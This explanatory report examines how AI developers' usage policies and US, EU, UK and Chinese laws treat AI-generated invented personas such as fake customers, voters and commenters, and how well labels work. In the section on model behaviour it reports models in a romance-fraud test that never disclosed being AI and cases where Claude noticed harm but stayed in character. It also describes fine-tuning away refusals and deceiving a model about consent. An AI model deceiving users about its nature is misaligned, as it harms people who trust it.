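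OpenAI's detailed list of banned fakes applies to politics. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that explains part of OpenAI's usage policies, prohibits "fake endorsements, fake testimonials, fake voter letters, fake comments" and other astroturfing. The restrictions apply to all users, including supporters with no connection to a campaign. OpenAI defines political campaigning as large-scale messages for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The Chinese team that posed as Americans angry about their electricity bills was arguing about data centres, which might not fit that definition. OpenAI would probably have to rely on its bans on lobbying or deceit. It has only the general ban on deceit and fraud to use against an invented beetroot customer.

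OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) set extra rules for companies that advertise through OpenAI. These companies are responsible for the accuracy of any testimonial or endorsement and for being able to back it up, which is impossible if the customer never existed. They may not use an unauthorised replica of "another person" or distribute misleading synthetic media.

OpenAI's tools can also write and adapt these advertisements, and tailor them to what a user is discussing with ChatGPT. Depending on the advertiser's settings, the advertisements may run automatically. OpenAI still holds the advertiser responsible for them, so the advertiser would be responsible if the software invented a satisfied customer.

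The table compares the main policies. Some cells have two answers because several policies combine an identity-based ban on impersonation with a deception-based rule on something else.

| Policy | Must a real person be involved? | Does it name invented personas? | Does it name fake reviews or testimonials? | Commerce as well as politics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Yes | Reviews | Yes |
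| OpenAI, general policy, November 2026 | For misuse of a likeness, yes; for deceit, no | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, political help page | No | No, but it names fake voter letters and comments | Testimonials and endorsements | Politics only |
| OpenAI, advertising terms, November 2026 | For replicas, yes; for misleading media, no | No | Advertisers must be able to back up testimonials | Advertisements only |
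| Google, December 2024 | For impersonation, yes; for false expertise, no | No | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | For impersonation, yes; for posing as human-made, no | No | Reviews | Yes |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | For impersonation, yes; for false identities, no | No, but it names fake accounts and false identities | Endorsements | Yes |

Each of these developers therefore has at least one rule that an operator can break without copying a real person. The accusation that developers protect only real people is true of some clauses, especially those on impersonation and likeness, but not of any company's rules as a whole.

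It is unclear how much it matters whether a developer's rules mention invented people specifically or only ban something broader, such as "deceit". OpenAI closed the accounts of the Iranian operators behind seven invented Western journalists, although its policy does not mention invented people. A general ban also covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

A rule that names fake reviews is clearer to customers than a general ban on fraud. A shop owner who would never commit "fraud" may see little wrong in writing a few reviews to get a new product started. Naming an abuse may also prompt a company to train its models against it, though Meta's Llama 2 shows that this doesn't always happen. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned fake reviews. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes Meta's technical report, which listed the risks that safety training was meant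 to reduce as crime, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice. The report gave examples of each, but none was a fake review.

### How the rules changed

Anthropic's rules did not mention fake personas at first, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned presenting the model's output as human-generated, which would have covered most of them. The policy also banned misleading reviews and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the industry's term for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them.

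Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year, prohibited impersonating real entities or creating fake personas to mislead others about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". The condition about consent makes sense for a real company, which can license its name, but not for a fake persona, because nobody can consent on its behalf. The clause reads like a rule about real identities that was extended to invented people. Anthropic has since dropped the phrase about consent and added one about how widely a view is held. The newer wording better fits invented crowds, because it covers misleading people about the number of supporters as well as who each supporter is.

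Anthropic has relaxed its rules on political uses. It used to ban all campaigning and lobbying, so customers could not use Claude to write a speech in which a cartoon character asks for votes, even though no voter would mistake the character for a real supporter. Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had found the ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. Since September 2025 it has prohibited only political uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target particular voters.

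The badger's speech is now probably allowed, which seems right. But the old rule was easier to enforce. A reviewer can tell from the text whether it asks for votes, but may not know whether the customer will publish it under a false name. OpenAI still bans large-scale campaign messages, whether or not they are openly artificial, to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI".

OpenAI once had a simpler rule for social media. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts, according to the list of changes at the end of its usage policies. Such a rule blocks many harmless jokes as well as sockpuppets, but the company can enforce it without guessing what a customer intends. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. A copy of its *Usage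 policies* from November 2025 includes the general ban on "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

### Pen names, satire and police work

Broad rules against deception can also prohibit people from speaking through an invented person for good reasons. Anthropic makes an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". Read literally, that would not protect a satirist who, like Jonathan Swift, left readers to work out that the work was satire. There is no explicit exception for pen names either. A dissident who used Claude to disguise her writing style and posted under a false name would be misleading readers about who wrote her words, and the rule's text does not distinguish her from a propagandist.

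Anthropic seems very unlikely to want to ban her. The company says it "may" act when it suspects a violation, so it could leave her alone. But she would depend on its discretion, and she might not want to explain her situation to an American company.

Google allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A film-maker who replaced persecuted witnesses' faces, as David France did in *Welcome to Chechnya*, would have a strong case under either test.

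A police force that wants a bot to pose as an invented person, such as a student protester, may need an AI company's permission before any court considers the matter. Anthropic prohibits tracking people's online activities and associations without their consent, including for police investigations, though it can agree to different terms with some government customers. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for law-enforcement uses. A police force can avoid these restrictions by choosing a supplier with looser rules.

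Aaru, which sells simulations of how groups of people think and behave, forbids customers to pass off the answers of simulated respondents as the opinions of human beings. It also forbids them to mislead others into believing that the answers are an "accurate, complete, or reliable representation" of human opinions. If the United Nations University had built its refugee avatar, Amina, with such a service, an aid agency that told donors she was simulated could still have broken the second rule by overstating how well she represented the views of people in the camp.

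### A senator and a mother

To enforce any of these rules, a company has to notice when a customer breaks them. Many developers say they train their models to refuse requests that would violate their policies, according to Stanford CRFM. Companies also check what customers are doing, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, for example, mentions both automated systems and human review.

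If a customer asks for a video of a famous senator recommending a liver supplement, a filter can check the request for the senator's name. It can also compare any uploaded photograph, or the face in the finished video, with pictures of well-known politicians. The company can refuse when there is a match, which will block some satire but little else of value.

Now suppose the customer asks for a 45-year-old mother in her kitchen, describing how the supplement gave her back her energy. The filter has no real person's name or face to check for. The customer might want her for a novel about a family ruined by quack medicine, a draft of an advertisement in which an actress will play her, a lesson on spotting fake testimonials, or posts on 300 TikTok accounts. The request might be the same in each case, and any deception would happen later, when somebody presented her as real.

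More accurate software would not solve this problem. Deepfake detectors can improve because real and generated files differ in ways that software can learn, but a novelist's request may be identical to a fraudster's. If one in 100 people who send that request intend to deceive, refusing it turns away 99 honest customers for every dishonest one.

AI companies have a better chance of spotting an elaborate operation than of spotting a shop owner who wants one fake review, because an elaborate operation shows them more of what the customer is doing. A request for 40 five-star reviews of the same supplement, each from a different customer and with a few spelling mistakes, makes the customer's purpose clearer. An instruction never to admit to being automated, like the one in the Chinese dating apps, is another warning sign. So is asking a model to decide which posts a character should like, which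 a novelist would not need.

Customers can give false explanations for their requests. When University of Zurich researchers had a model profile Reddit users, they told it that the users had given informed consent. This was untrue, and the model had no way to check. If an operator uses one company's model to write a fictional mother's story and another's to generate her face, the first company may never see the image.

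### Famous faces and unknown ones

In practice, filters of this kind distinguish people they recognise from people they don't, which only partly separates real people from invented ones. A request for a statement by "Sarah Mitchell, a nurse from Leeds" might refer to a real nurse or to nobody, and a model may be unable to determine which. A filter would have been no more likely to recognise the name of Debbie Nederlof, the German optician whose photographs were used for the invented Trump supporter "Luna". OpenAI's likeness rule protects her as much as it protects a senator, but a filter based on a list of famous names would not protect her.

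An uploaded photograph is a better clue that a real person is involved. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children, xAI announced that it had blocked the editing of images of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Tatva, an Indian news site, reported that users could still make similar pictures of imaginary characters.

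An identity-based rule makes sense in this case because the main victim is the woman in the photograph. It does not protect men who pay for pictures of an imaginary soldier because they think she is real.

Even this rule depends on telling real people from invented ones. If software has to decide from a photograph alone, it will mistake some real women for AI characters, and they will lose their protection. Claude Fable 5 made this mistake with some of the real portraits in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

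### What models do when asked

Most tests of whether models refuse such requests have been about elections or posing as human. In 2024 Williams and colleagues published DisElect, a collection of 2,200 requests for material that could be used in a British election disinformation campaign. They sent the requests to 13 language models, and most broadly complied. The few that refused also refused some harmless requests about elections, so they may have been reacting to the subject rather than to the deception. These models are now old, and the results don't show how a newer one would respond to a request to create a fake customer.

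In a more recent test by the romance-fraud researchers Gressel and colleagues, three models playing a friendly stranger never disclosed that they were AI. Anthropic's policy at the time already prohibited using Claude to convince people that they were talking to a human.

This doesn't mean the models should have broken character every time. A usage policy binds the customer, who might already have told the user that the character is AI. Anthropic requires apps and chatbots that deal with the public to tell users they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each chat or somewhere in the product's interface. A model that receives only the text of the conversation can't see the interface. If a user has opened an app labelled "AI companion", a character who insists she is human may be part of the entertainment. In the Chinese dating apps, that claim helped swindle users, because the studio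 advertised the service as fully human.

The model could still treat a sincere question differently from a playful one, and a user who mentions a serious illness gives it another reason to break character. A lack of information does not fully explain the few dating-app conversations in which Claude noticed the harm but stayed in character.

All the personas in Gressel and colleagues' test were invented, so it cannot show whether models protect real people better than invented ones. A tester could find out by asking each model for the same endorsement from a senator, from an obscure living person who had agreed to take part, and from an invented person. If models refused only the senator's endorsement, they would be protecting people for being famous rather than for being real. The test should also include some plainly fictional uses, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would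 get a perfect score.

Companies can also act once they have seen what a customer did across many requests, though by then the customer may already have deceived people. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026).

### Models that anyone can download

Closing an account stops someone from using a model only if they need an account to use it. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the file of numbers that makes the model work, and anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The developer doesn't see their requests and has no account to close.

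Meta's licence for Llama 4 bans fake reviews, and Meta could in theory sue a violator. It would first have to discover that a particular review came from Llama, and then find out who had been running the model.

Meta has since released a model with fewer conditions. Muse Glimmer came out in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. The description in Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* excludes deceptive uses from the model's intended scope only if they break the law or the licence. It also mentions a usage policy, but has only the word "link" in brackets where the address should be. People downloaded this version more than 136,000 times in a month, presumably mostly for ordinary purposes.

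Muse Glimmer can run without an internet connection on a computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. It produces only text, so it could write the mother's testimonial but not generate her face. Meta trained it to refuse harmful requests and recommends that developers add their own safeguards. But anyone who has the model's file can train it further until it stops refusing, and a person using it to invent customers has no reason to add safeguards.

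Rules on the leading commercial models may still put off casual users and make large operations more expensive. But they offer audiences limited protection, because playing an invented person does not seem to require the best models. Llama 3.1, which Meta released for download in 2024, passed for human more than half the time in Jones and Bergen's Turing test when it was given a persona. Free video models, like those Leotta and colleagues used, can generate the face.

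## Does the law cover people who do not exist?

A government can fine someone who runs a downloaded model at home, even though the developer cannot close that person's account. Some laws, like some of the developers' rules, protect the identities of real people, so they usually don't cover invented ones. Other laws clearly or arguably do, including a European rule on labelling, a New York law on advertisements and an American ban on fake reviews.

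### Laws that need a real victim

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, so a singer can sue someone who clones her voice without permission. The Act defines an individual as a human being, living or dead, so it protects Elvis Presley but not Jessica Foster, the AI-generated soldier. Foster's admirers cannot sue under it for being fooled, because the right belongs to the person depicted.

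Such laws have gaps even for real people. Protzmann points out that they vary from state to state and generally cover only commercial uses, and that copyright does not usually protect a face or a way of speaking. The U.S. Copyright Office has proposed a federal right against unauthorised replicas for everyone, famous or not. Even if Congress enacted it, the right would not cover people who have never lived.

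American election laws often have the same limit. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law defines such a video as one that appears to show "a real person performing an action that did not occur in reality". That definition covers a fake video of a senator taking a bribe, but not a video of an invented nurse from Houston who says she is switching parties, even if both are meant to influence the election. If the nurse falsely accuses the senator of taking a bribe, he may be able to sue for defamation, because the accusation is about a real person.

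Unlike some states, Wisconsin regulates AI-generated political advertisements even if they show no real person. Since 2024 it has required political committees to label any advertisement that contains AI-generated audio or video. This would cover an advertisement featuring the nurse if a committee paid for it. It would probably not help much with the pro-Trump avatars on TikTok, since nobody knows who ran them or whether any campaign was involved.

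### What the EU means by "deep fake"

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" must disclose that it is artificial. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure by the time they first encounter the content, so a hidden watermark is not enough.

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone would wrongly take for genuine or true. On a plain reading, the word "existing" excludes Jessica Foster, at least when she is alone in the picture.

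The EU's executive reads it differently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, divide the definition into four tests:

1. The content must closely resemble its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. The subject must exist, but it is enough that it "can plausibly exist" or could have done.
3. The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. Persons include "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas".
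4. The content must be capable of misleading somebody about whether it is genuine or true. The maker need not have intended this, and has to consider everyone likely to see it, including children and older people.

On this reading, the second test excludes little except impossible things, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. An advertisement therefore needs a deep-fake label if it shows an invented mother praising a supplement, but not if it shows mice arguing about cheese.

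The Act has a lighter rule for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, whose makers can place the disclosure where it won't spoil the work. The European Commission's examples of deep fakes that don't qualify include a video of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product and a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use one. Both need the ordinary label, as does satire that some of the audience might take seriously.

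People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to label anything. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this exemption covers individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. A retired man acting for himself could invent 50 neighbours who admire his favourite candidate and label none of them. The exemption ends when someone regularly makes money from the activity or does it as part of a job. Supplement sellers who live on commission would therefore have to label their invented customers. At a troll farm, the duty would fall on the organisation, not its employees.

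Foster's operator sells pictures, which makes the activity professional, and the Act can apply to operators outside Europe who post to the open internet. But pictures generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, and Foster gained her first million followers well before then.

The rules for text are much narrower. Publishers must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics or health. Even then, they can omit the label if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for it under a publicly available name. An anonymous operator who glances over 300 political comments before posting them would not meet those conditions. The articles by invented Western journalists run from Iran might have met them, because real editors accepted the articles and real publications were responsible for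 them. A propagandist who writes 300 comments himself, under 300 invented names, does not have to label them, because AI did not write them.

A separate part of Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems for talking to people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission mentions AI companions and social-media bots as examples. The Chinese studio's automated dating profiles would break this rule if it offered them in the EU. The rule may not cover messages sent by the studio's paid workers, because it does not apply when a person has properly reviewed an AI message and sent it. It is debatable whether picking one of three suggested replies counts as proper review.

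Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a studio with a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €15,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, not just a person depicted, can complain to the national authority.

### Would the wide reading survive in court?

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. A company fined over an invented influencer would have a serious argument that "existing" covers only real people. The German version of the Act uses *wirklich*, which means real, and the French uses *existants*. The wide reading also makes the word almost redundant. The Commission uses it to exclude dragons, but a dragon would already fail the fourth test, since hardly anyone would take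 it for authentic. Courts are also reluctant to uphold a fine when people could not tell from the law's text that their conduct was forbidden.

The word "events" poses a difficulty for the narrow reading. A fake video of an explosion that never happened does not show an existing event, yet a law on deep fakes should cover it. If "existing events" can include events that could have happened but did not, it is hard to see why "existing persons" cannot include people who could have lived but did not. The Act's preamble also gives deception and manipulation, alongside impersonation, as reasons for the labelling rules, and a fake person who resembles no one in particular can still deceive an audience.

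The Court often gives a law's purpose more weight than a single word. The wide reading probably has a slightly better than even chance of winning in a dispute over whether a video needs a label, and a lower chance if the first case involves a large fine.

The answer matters only in some cases. Foster's pictures with Donald Trump are deep fakes on either reading, because Trump exists. A picture of a fake customer holding a real bottle of pills may also be a deep fake on either reading, because the bottle exists. EU consumer law has also banned fake customer reviews and endorsements since 2022, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. The narrow reading would mainly exempt depictions of an invented person who is alone in an invented place and selling nothing, such as a woman in a parked car explaining how she will vote.

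### New York's label for invented performers

Unlike Tennessee's law, which covers real people, New York's applies only when the person on screen is not an identifiable real person. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December 2025, the same day as a companion bill on digital replicas of dead performers, and it took effect on 9 June 2026 as section 396-b of the state's General Business Law.

The New York State Senate's bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer", meaning a digital creation, made or altered with generative AI or other software, that is intended to look like a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A copy of a famous actress falls outside this definition, but other New York laws on consent cover it. The law firm Loeb &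 Loeb notes in *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'* that the definition closely follows one in the actors' union's contract for commercials. The union, SAG-AFTRA, was the law's biggest supporter, according to Huamani's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). Its members lose work to synthetic performers whether or not audiences are fooled, which may explain why the law requires disclosure even when an advertisement misleads no one.

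The duty applies only to advertisers with "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic, not those who merely should have known. Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026) explains that an earlier draft also counted the knowledge of an advertiser's agents and employees, but the legislature removed those words. Keeping careful records of how its advertisements are made may therefore give a company the knowledge that triggers the duty. The law firm still recommends keeping them, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court.

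There are several exceptions:

- audio advertisements
- advertisements that use AI solely to translate a human performer's words
- promotions for films, games and similar works, if the synthetic performer appears in them in a way consistent with the work itself
- newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media that merely carry the advertisement

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a supplement brand makes ten unlabelled AI videos a day for a year. The brand could owe about $18.2 million if each video counts separately, or $1,000 if the whole campaign counts as one violation.

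It is also unclear who would have to pay. Croke Fairchild thinks the law mainly targets the company whose product appears in the advertisement, not an agency that makes it. That could complicate cases like Rosabella's, where outside creators make videos for commission. The creator may not be selling his own product, and the brand may claim that it neither made the video nor knew the woman in it was artificial. The law names no agency to enforce it and gives consumers no express right to sue, though the state's attorney general can probably enforce it. As of the end of August, the firm knew of no major lawsuit challenging the law and no official guidance on it.

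Advertisers objected to the law while the legislature was considering it. Huamani quotes the American Association of Advertising Agencies as saying the law would inject "compliance uncertainty into the advertising process". The unanswered questions about knowledge, penalties and responsibility give that complaint some support, though adding a few words to a video costs little.

A more basic objection is that the label may not make the advertisement honest. As Protzmann argued, the label "AI-generated" cannot fix a testimonial that implies real experience. Croke Fairchild goes further and treats an AI-generated customer's endorsement as unlawful with or without a label. That may be slightly too strong, because the federal rule it relies on covers messages that consumers are likely to take for a real customer's experience. A seller could perhaps avoid giving that impression with a large notice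 saying that the woman does not exist and that no customer has reported these results, but the advertisement would then have little persuasive force.

New York's law also leaves out politics. The law firm MSK quotes the bill's official justification, which says that synthetic performers contribute to "a false news narrative". But the labelling duty applies only to businesses advertising goods or services, so the law doesn't require a label on an avatar in a campaign video. An invented commentator played by a hired actor doesn't need a label either, even in an advertisement, because the performer is real.

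### The American ban on invented customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has a simpler and much harsher rule. It took full effect in October 2024 and forbids a business to write, create or sell a review or testimonial that misrepresents "that the reviewer or testimonialist exists", whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), which has the full text attached, puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

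The FTC's rule against fake reviews and testimonials applies no matter how someone made the fake. NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) gives AI-generated reviews as an example of what the rule prohibits, but someone who writes fake reviews by hand also breaks it. So does a seller who hires a real actress to praise beetroot she has never eaten.

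A business that only buys fake reviews of its products, or spreads fake testimonials about them, is liable if it knew or should have known they were false. This standard is stricter than New York's, which requires actual knowledge. A brand that asks freelancers for dozens of customer videos a week, and never asks how they found the customers, would have trouble showing that it had no reason to know the videos were fake.

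The rule also bans buying or selling fake followers, likes and comments, including those from accounts "not associated with a real individual". The ban applies if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake and misrepresents its influence for a commercial purpose.

The rule covers invented doctors less clearly. It defines a consumer testimonial as a message that people are likely to take for the views or experience of someone who has used the product. A "doctor" who says he takes the powder probably gives a testimonial, while one who only recommends it to patients may not. The FTC could still pursue whoever created the second doctor under its general ban on deceptive practices, but it usually cannot seek civil penalties under that ban for a first offence.

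In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) took them as a sign that the agency would enforce the rule in its own right, not just when other investigations turned up violations. The cases since then have also included other accusations.

The case closest to synthetic personas concerned TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. In April 2026, the FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that bots ran social-media profiles "masquerading as belonging to real, existing users" and commented on TruHeight's pages. The FTC wrote in a summary that the company had paid a vendor to create them. According to the FTC, the final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but TruHeight and its two principals had to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest.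 At the maximum penalty per violation, 76 violations would have cost more than $4 million. The order also forbids the company and its principals from falsely representing that a reviewer exists.

In May 2026 the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service, which claimed to send out repair technicians but had none. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the defendants allegedly put pictures of real people on fake reviews. The government could bring the case without finding the people pictured, because the Consumer Reviews Rule protects customers.

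Other recent cases about reviews do not involve invented people. Newsroom America reported that the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million over allegations that included suppressing negative reviews. Hiding real customers' opinions can mislead shoppers as badly as inventing customers.

The FTC has become more lenient towards companies that supply the tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving subscribers the means to generate false reviews, and an order banned the company from offering any service that generated reviews. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates December 22-26 2025* (2026) reports that the FTC later set the order aside. The FTC concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case in 2024, was by then the agency's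 chairman.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a real customer may want help writing a review, and the tool cannot distinguish her from a fraudster. The argument is weaker when a service adds details the user never provided, as the FTC had said Rytr's did. A shop that posts the invented details is still liable, but the government has to find each shop separately.

### Britain and China

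Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. A review is fake if it is presented as based on a person's genuine experience but is not. Nobody has to prove that the reviewer does not exist, which would be hard. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out, whereas the American rule exempts websites that merely host reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

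China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, are broader than any of the Western laws discussed here because they depend on how content was made, not on whom it depicts or what it is for. AI services must add visible labels to realistic synthetic content and hidden ones to the file's metadata. Users who post AI-generated text, pictures, audio or video must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark suspected AI content. The measures therefore cover AI-generated posts from invented customers, voters and commenters, but not comments that a person writes under any number of other names.

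The Chinese measures mainly govern services offered inside China, so they do not stop Chinese teams from posing as Americans abroad. They also operate alongside rules that require people to register with platforms under their real names, so a dissident using a false name and a generated face would be safer under a law that covered less.

### Why American law treats voters differently from customers

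The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover misleading advertising, so the FTC can ban invented customers with little risk of losing in court. New York's required label is less secure because advertisers must include it even when their advertisement is not misleading. Courts generally allow governments to require plain factual disclosures that prevent deception, but Croke Fairchild considers a challenge likely enough to watch for. The law also faces some political risk because the White House issued an order against state AI laws on the day Hochul signed the law.

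Political speech gets much stronger protection, even when it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied about having won the Medal of Honor. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law that had made his lie a crime, because the government may not punish a statement just because it is untrue. Congress replaced it with a law against lying about medals to obtain money or other tangible benefits. By the same reasoning, the government could more easily punish the operator of an invented soldier for defrauding her admirers than for using her to make them proud of the army.

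The Court has also protected people who hide who they are. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In 1995 the Court ruled in her favour, partly because people may write anonymously for fear of retaliation. The ruling was about withholding a name, so it does not settle whether one person may pose as 300 parents. But a law against doing so would still have to allow anonymous leaflets like McIntyre's.

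Texas had something close to a deception-based rule for politics, which made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message in order to influence an election, whether the false source was real or invented. The state's highest criminal court struck down that provision in 2024 for violating the First Amendment. The provision was in the same section of the election code as the ban on deepfake videos.

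Even laws that protect real candidates can fail in court. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a campaign advertisement using an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged a Californian law against deceptive AI content in elections, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025. A ban on invented voters would probably be harder to defend, because the state could not point to a candidate whose words someone had faked.

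Legislators can still require some disclosure. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld rules that make the sponsors of certain campaign advertisements identify themselves, and Wisconsin's label follows that approach. Congress can also restrict foreigners' spending on American elections. In 2018 prosecutors charged 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, mainly with conspiring to defraud the United States, a charge that did not require a real person behind each fake account. Some of them were also charged with identity theft for using real Americans' details. The defendants were in Russia, where American courts could not reach them.

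California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closest to banning invented voters. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. But an account counts as a bot only if a person is responsible for almost none of its posts or actions. The operators of the TikTok avatars seem to have typed their own captions, so they could argue that the law does not apply to them.

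The law restricts people who comment on policy outside an election even less. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million it received were fake. One college student submitted more than 7.7 million of them under made-up names. Companies working for a campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted millions of others under the names of real people who had not agreed. The attorney general's $4.4 million in settlements, announced in 2021, were with companies that had used real people's names.

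The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. OpenAI can therefore forbid large-scale campaign messages that Congress could not.

### One invented woman, three parts

The invented mother in her kitchen could appear in three roles. As a customer, she says in a supplement company's video that the product restored her energy. As a voter, she appears in a video paid for by a political committee and urges people to support its candidate. As a commenter, she is only a name under AI-written remarks about a new data centre, which the same committee posts on a news site. In the table, each law is assumed to apply where she appears.

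| Law | Customer | Voter | Commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, likeness | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Texas, election deepfakes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Wisconsin, political advertisements | Not covered | Needs a label | Not covered |
| California, bots | Covered only if a bot runs her account | Covered only if a bot runs her account | Not covered, unless a vote is at stake |
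| New York, section 396-b | Needs a label | Not covered | Not covered |
| FTC rule on reviews | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU, Article 50 | Needs a label, if the wide reading holds or the real product is shown | Needs a label, if the wide reading holds | Needs a label, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes public responsibility |
| UK, fake reviews | Banned, if her video counts as a review | Not covered | Not covered |
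| China, labelling | Needs a label | Needs a label | Needs a label |

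## Do labels, platform enforcement and proof of personhood work?

In New York and China, and probably in the EU, a seller who puts an invented customer in a video advertisement must label her as AI-generated. Experiments suggest that such labels reduce the effect of a false story, but that much of the effect remains. Platforms also delete fake accounts, and some researchers want account holders to prove that they are human. Both measures work better against many invented people than against a single convincing one.

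### Labels on arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether labeling an AI-written argument makes it less persuasive. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about its author.

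The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no detectable difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (margin of error about ±1.8 points), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so few can have overlooked it.

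Gallegos and colleagues used a label that called the AI an expert. They also chose subjects on which few people have firm views, and corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. A plain "AI-generated" label on a less accurate message might reduce its persuasiveness more.

Other experiments have found a penalty for labeling text as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. But people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes another experiment, in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

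### Labels on claimed experiences

Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't change whether its argument is sound. If the message says that a drug costs less in Canada, the reader can check the price regardless of who wrote it. But if a woman says that beetroot cured her tiredness, her word is the only evidence, and if she doesn't exist, nobody has vouched for the claim. A viewer who understood the label should therefore give her story no weight. Gallegos and colleagues also expected labels to matter more for personal, human-sounding messages, but they did not test this.

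Two sets of experiments with video come closer to that case. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues had 1,250 British adults read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched an AI-generated woman say on a podcast that she had seen a local politician driving the car. Some first read a warning that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake" and was probably false. Those who read the warning were less inclined to think the politician guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video.

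In a second experiment of the same size, a voice-over introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the mention of convictions removed only about half of the effect the video had with the doctor introduction and no warning.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports experiments that used deepfake videos of invented people confessing. In two experiments a local official admitted taking a bribe, and in a third a vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer admitted eating meat. The table gives the share of participants who concluded from the video that the person was guilty.

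| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, with a specific warning | Confession drowned out by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 2022 | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| Official, 2023 | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| Influencer, 2024 | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

About half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. Some others may have disbelieved the warning, but that does not explain the result.

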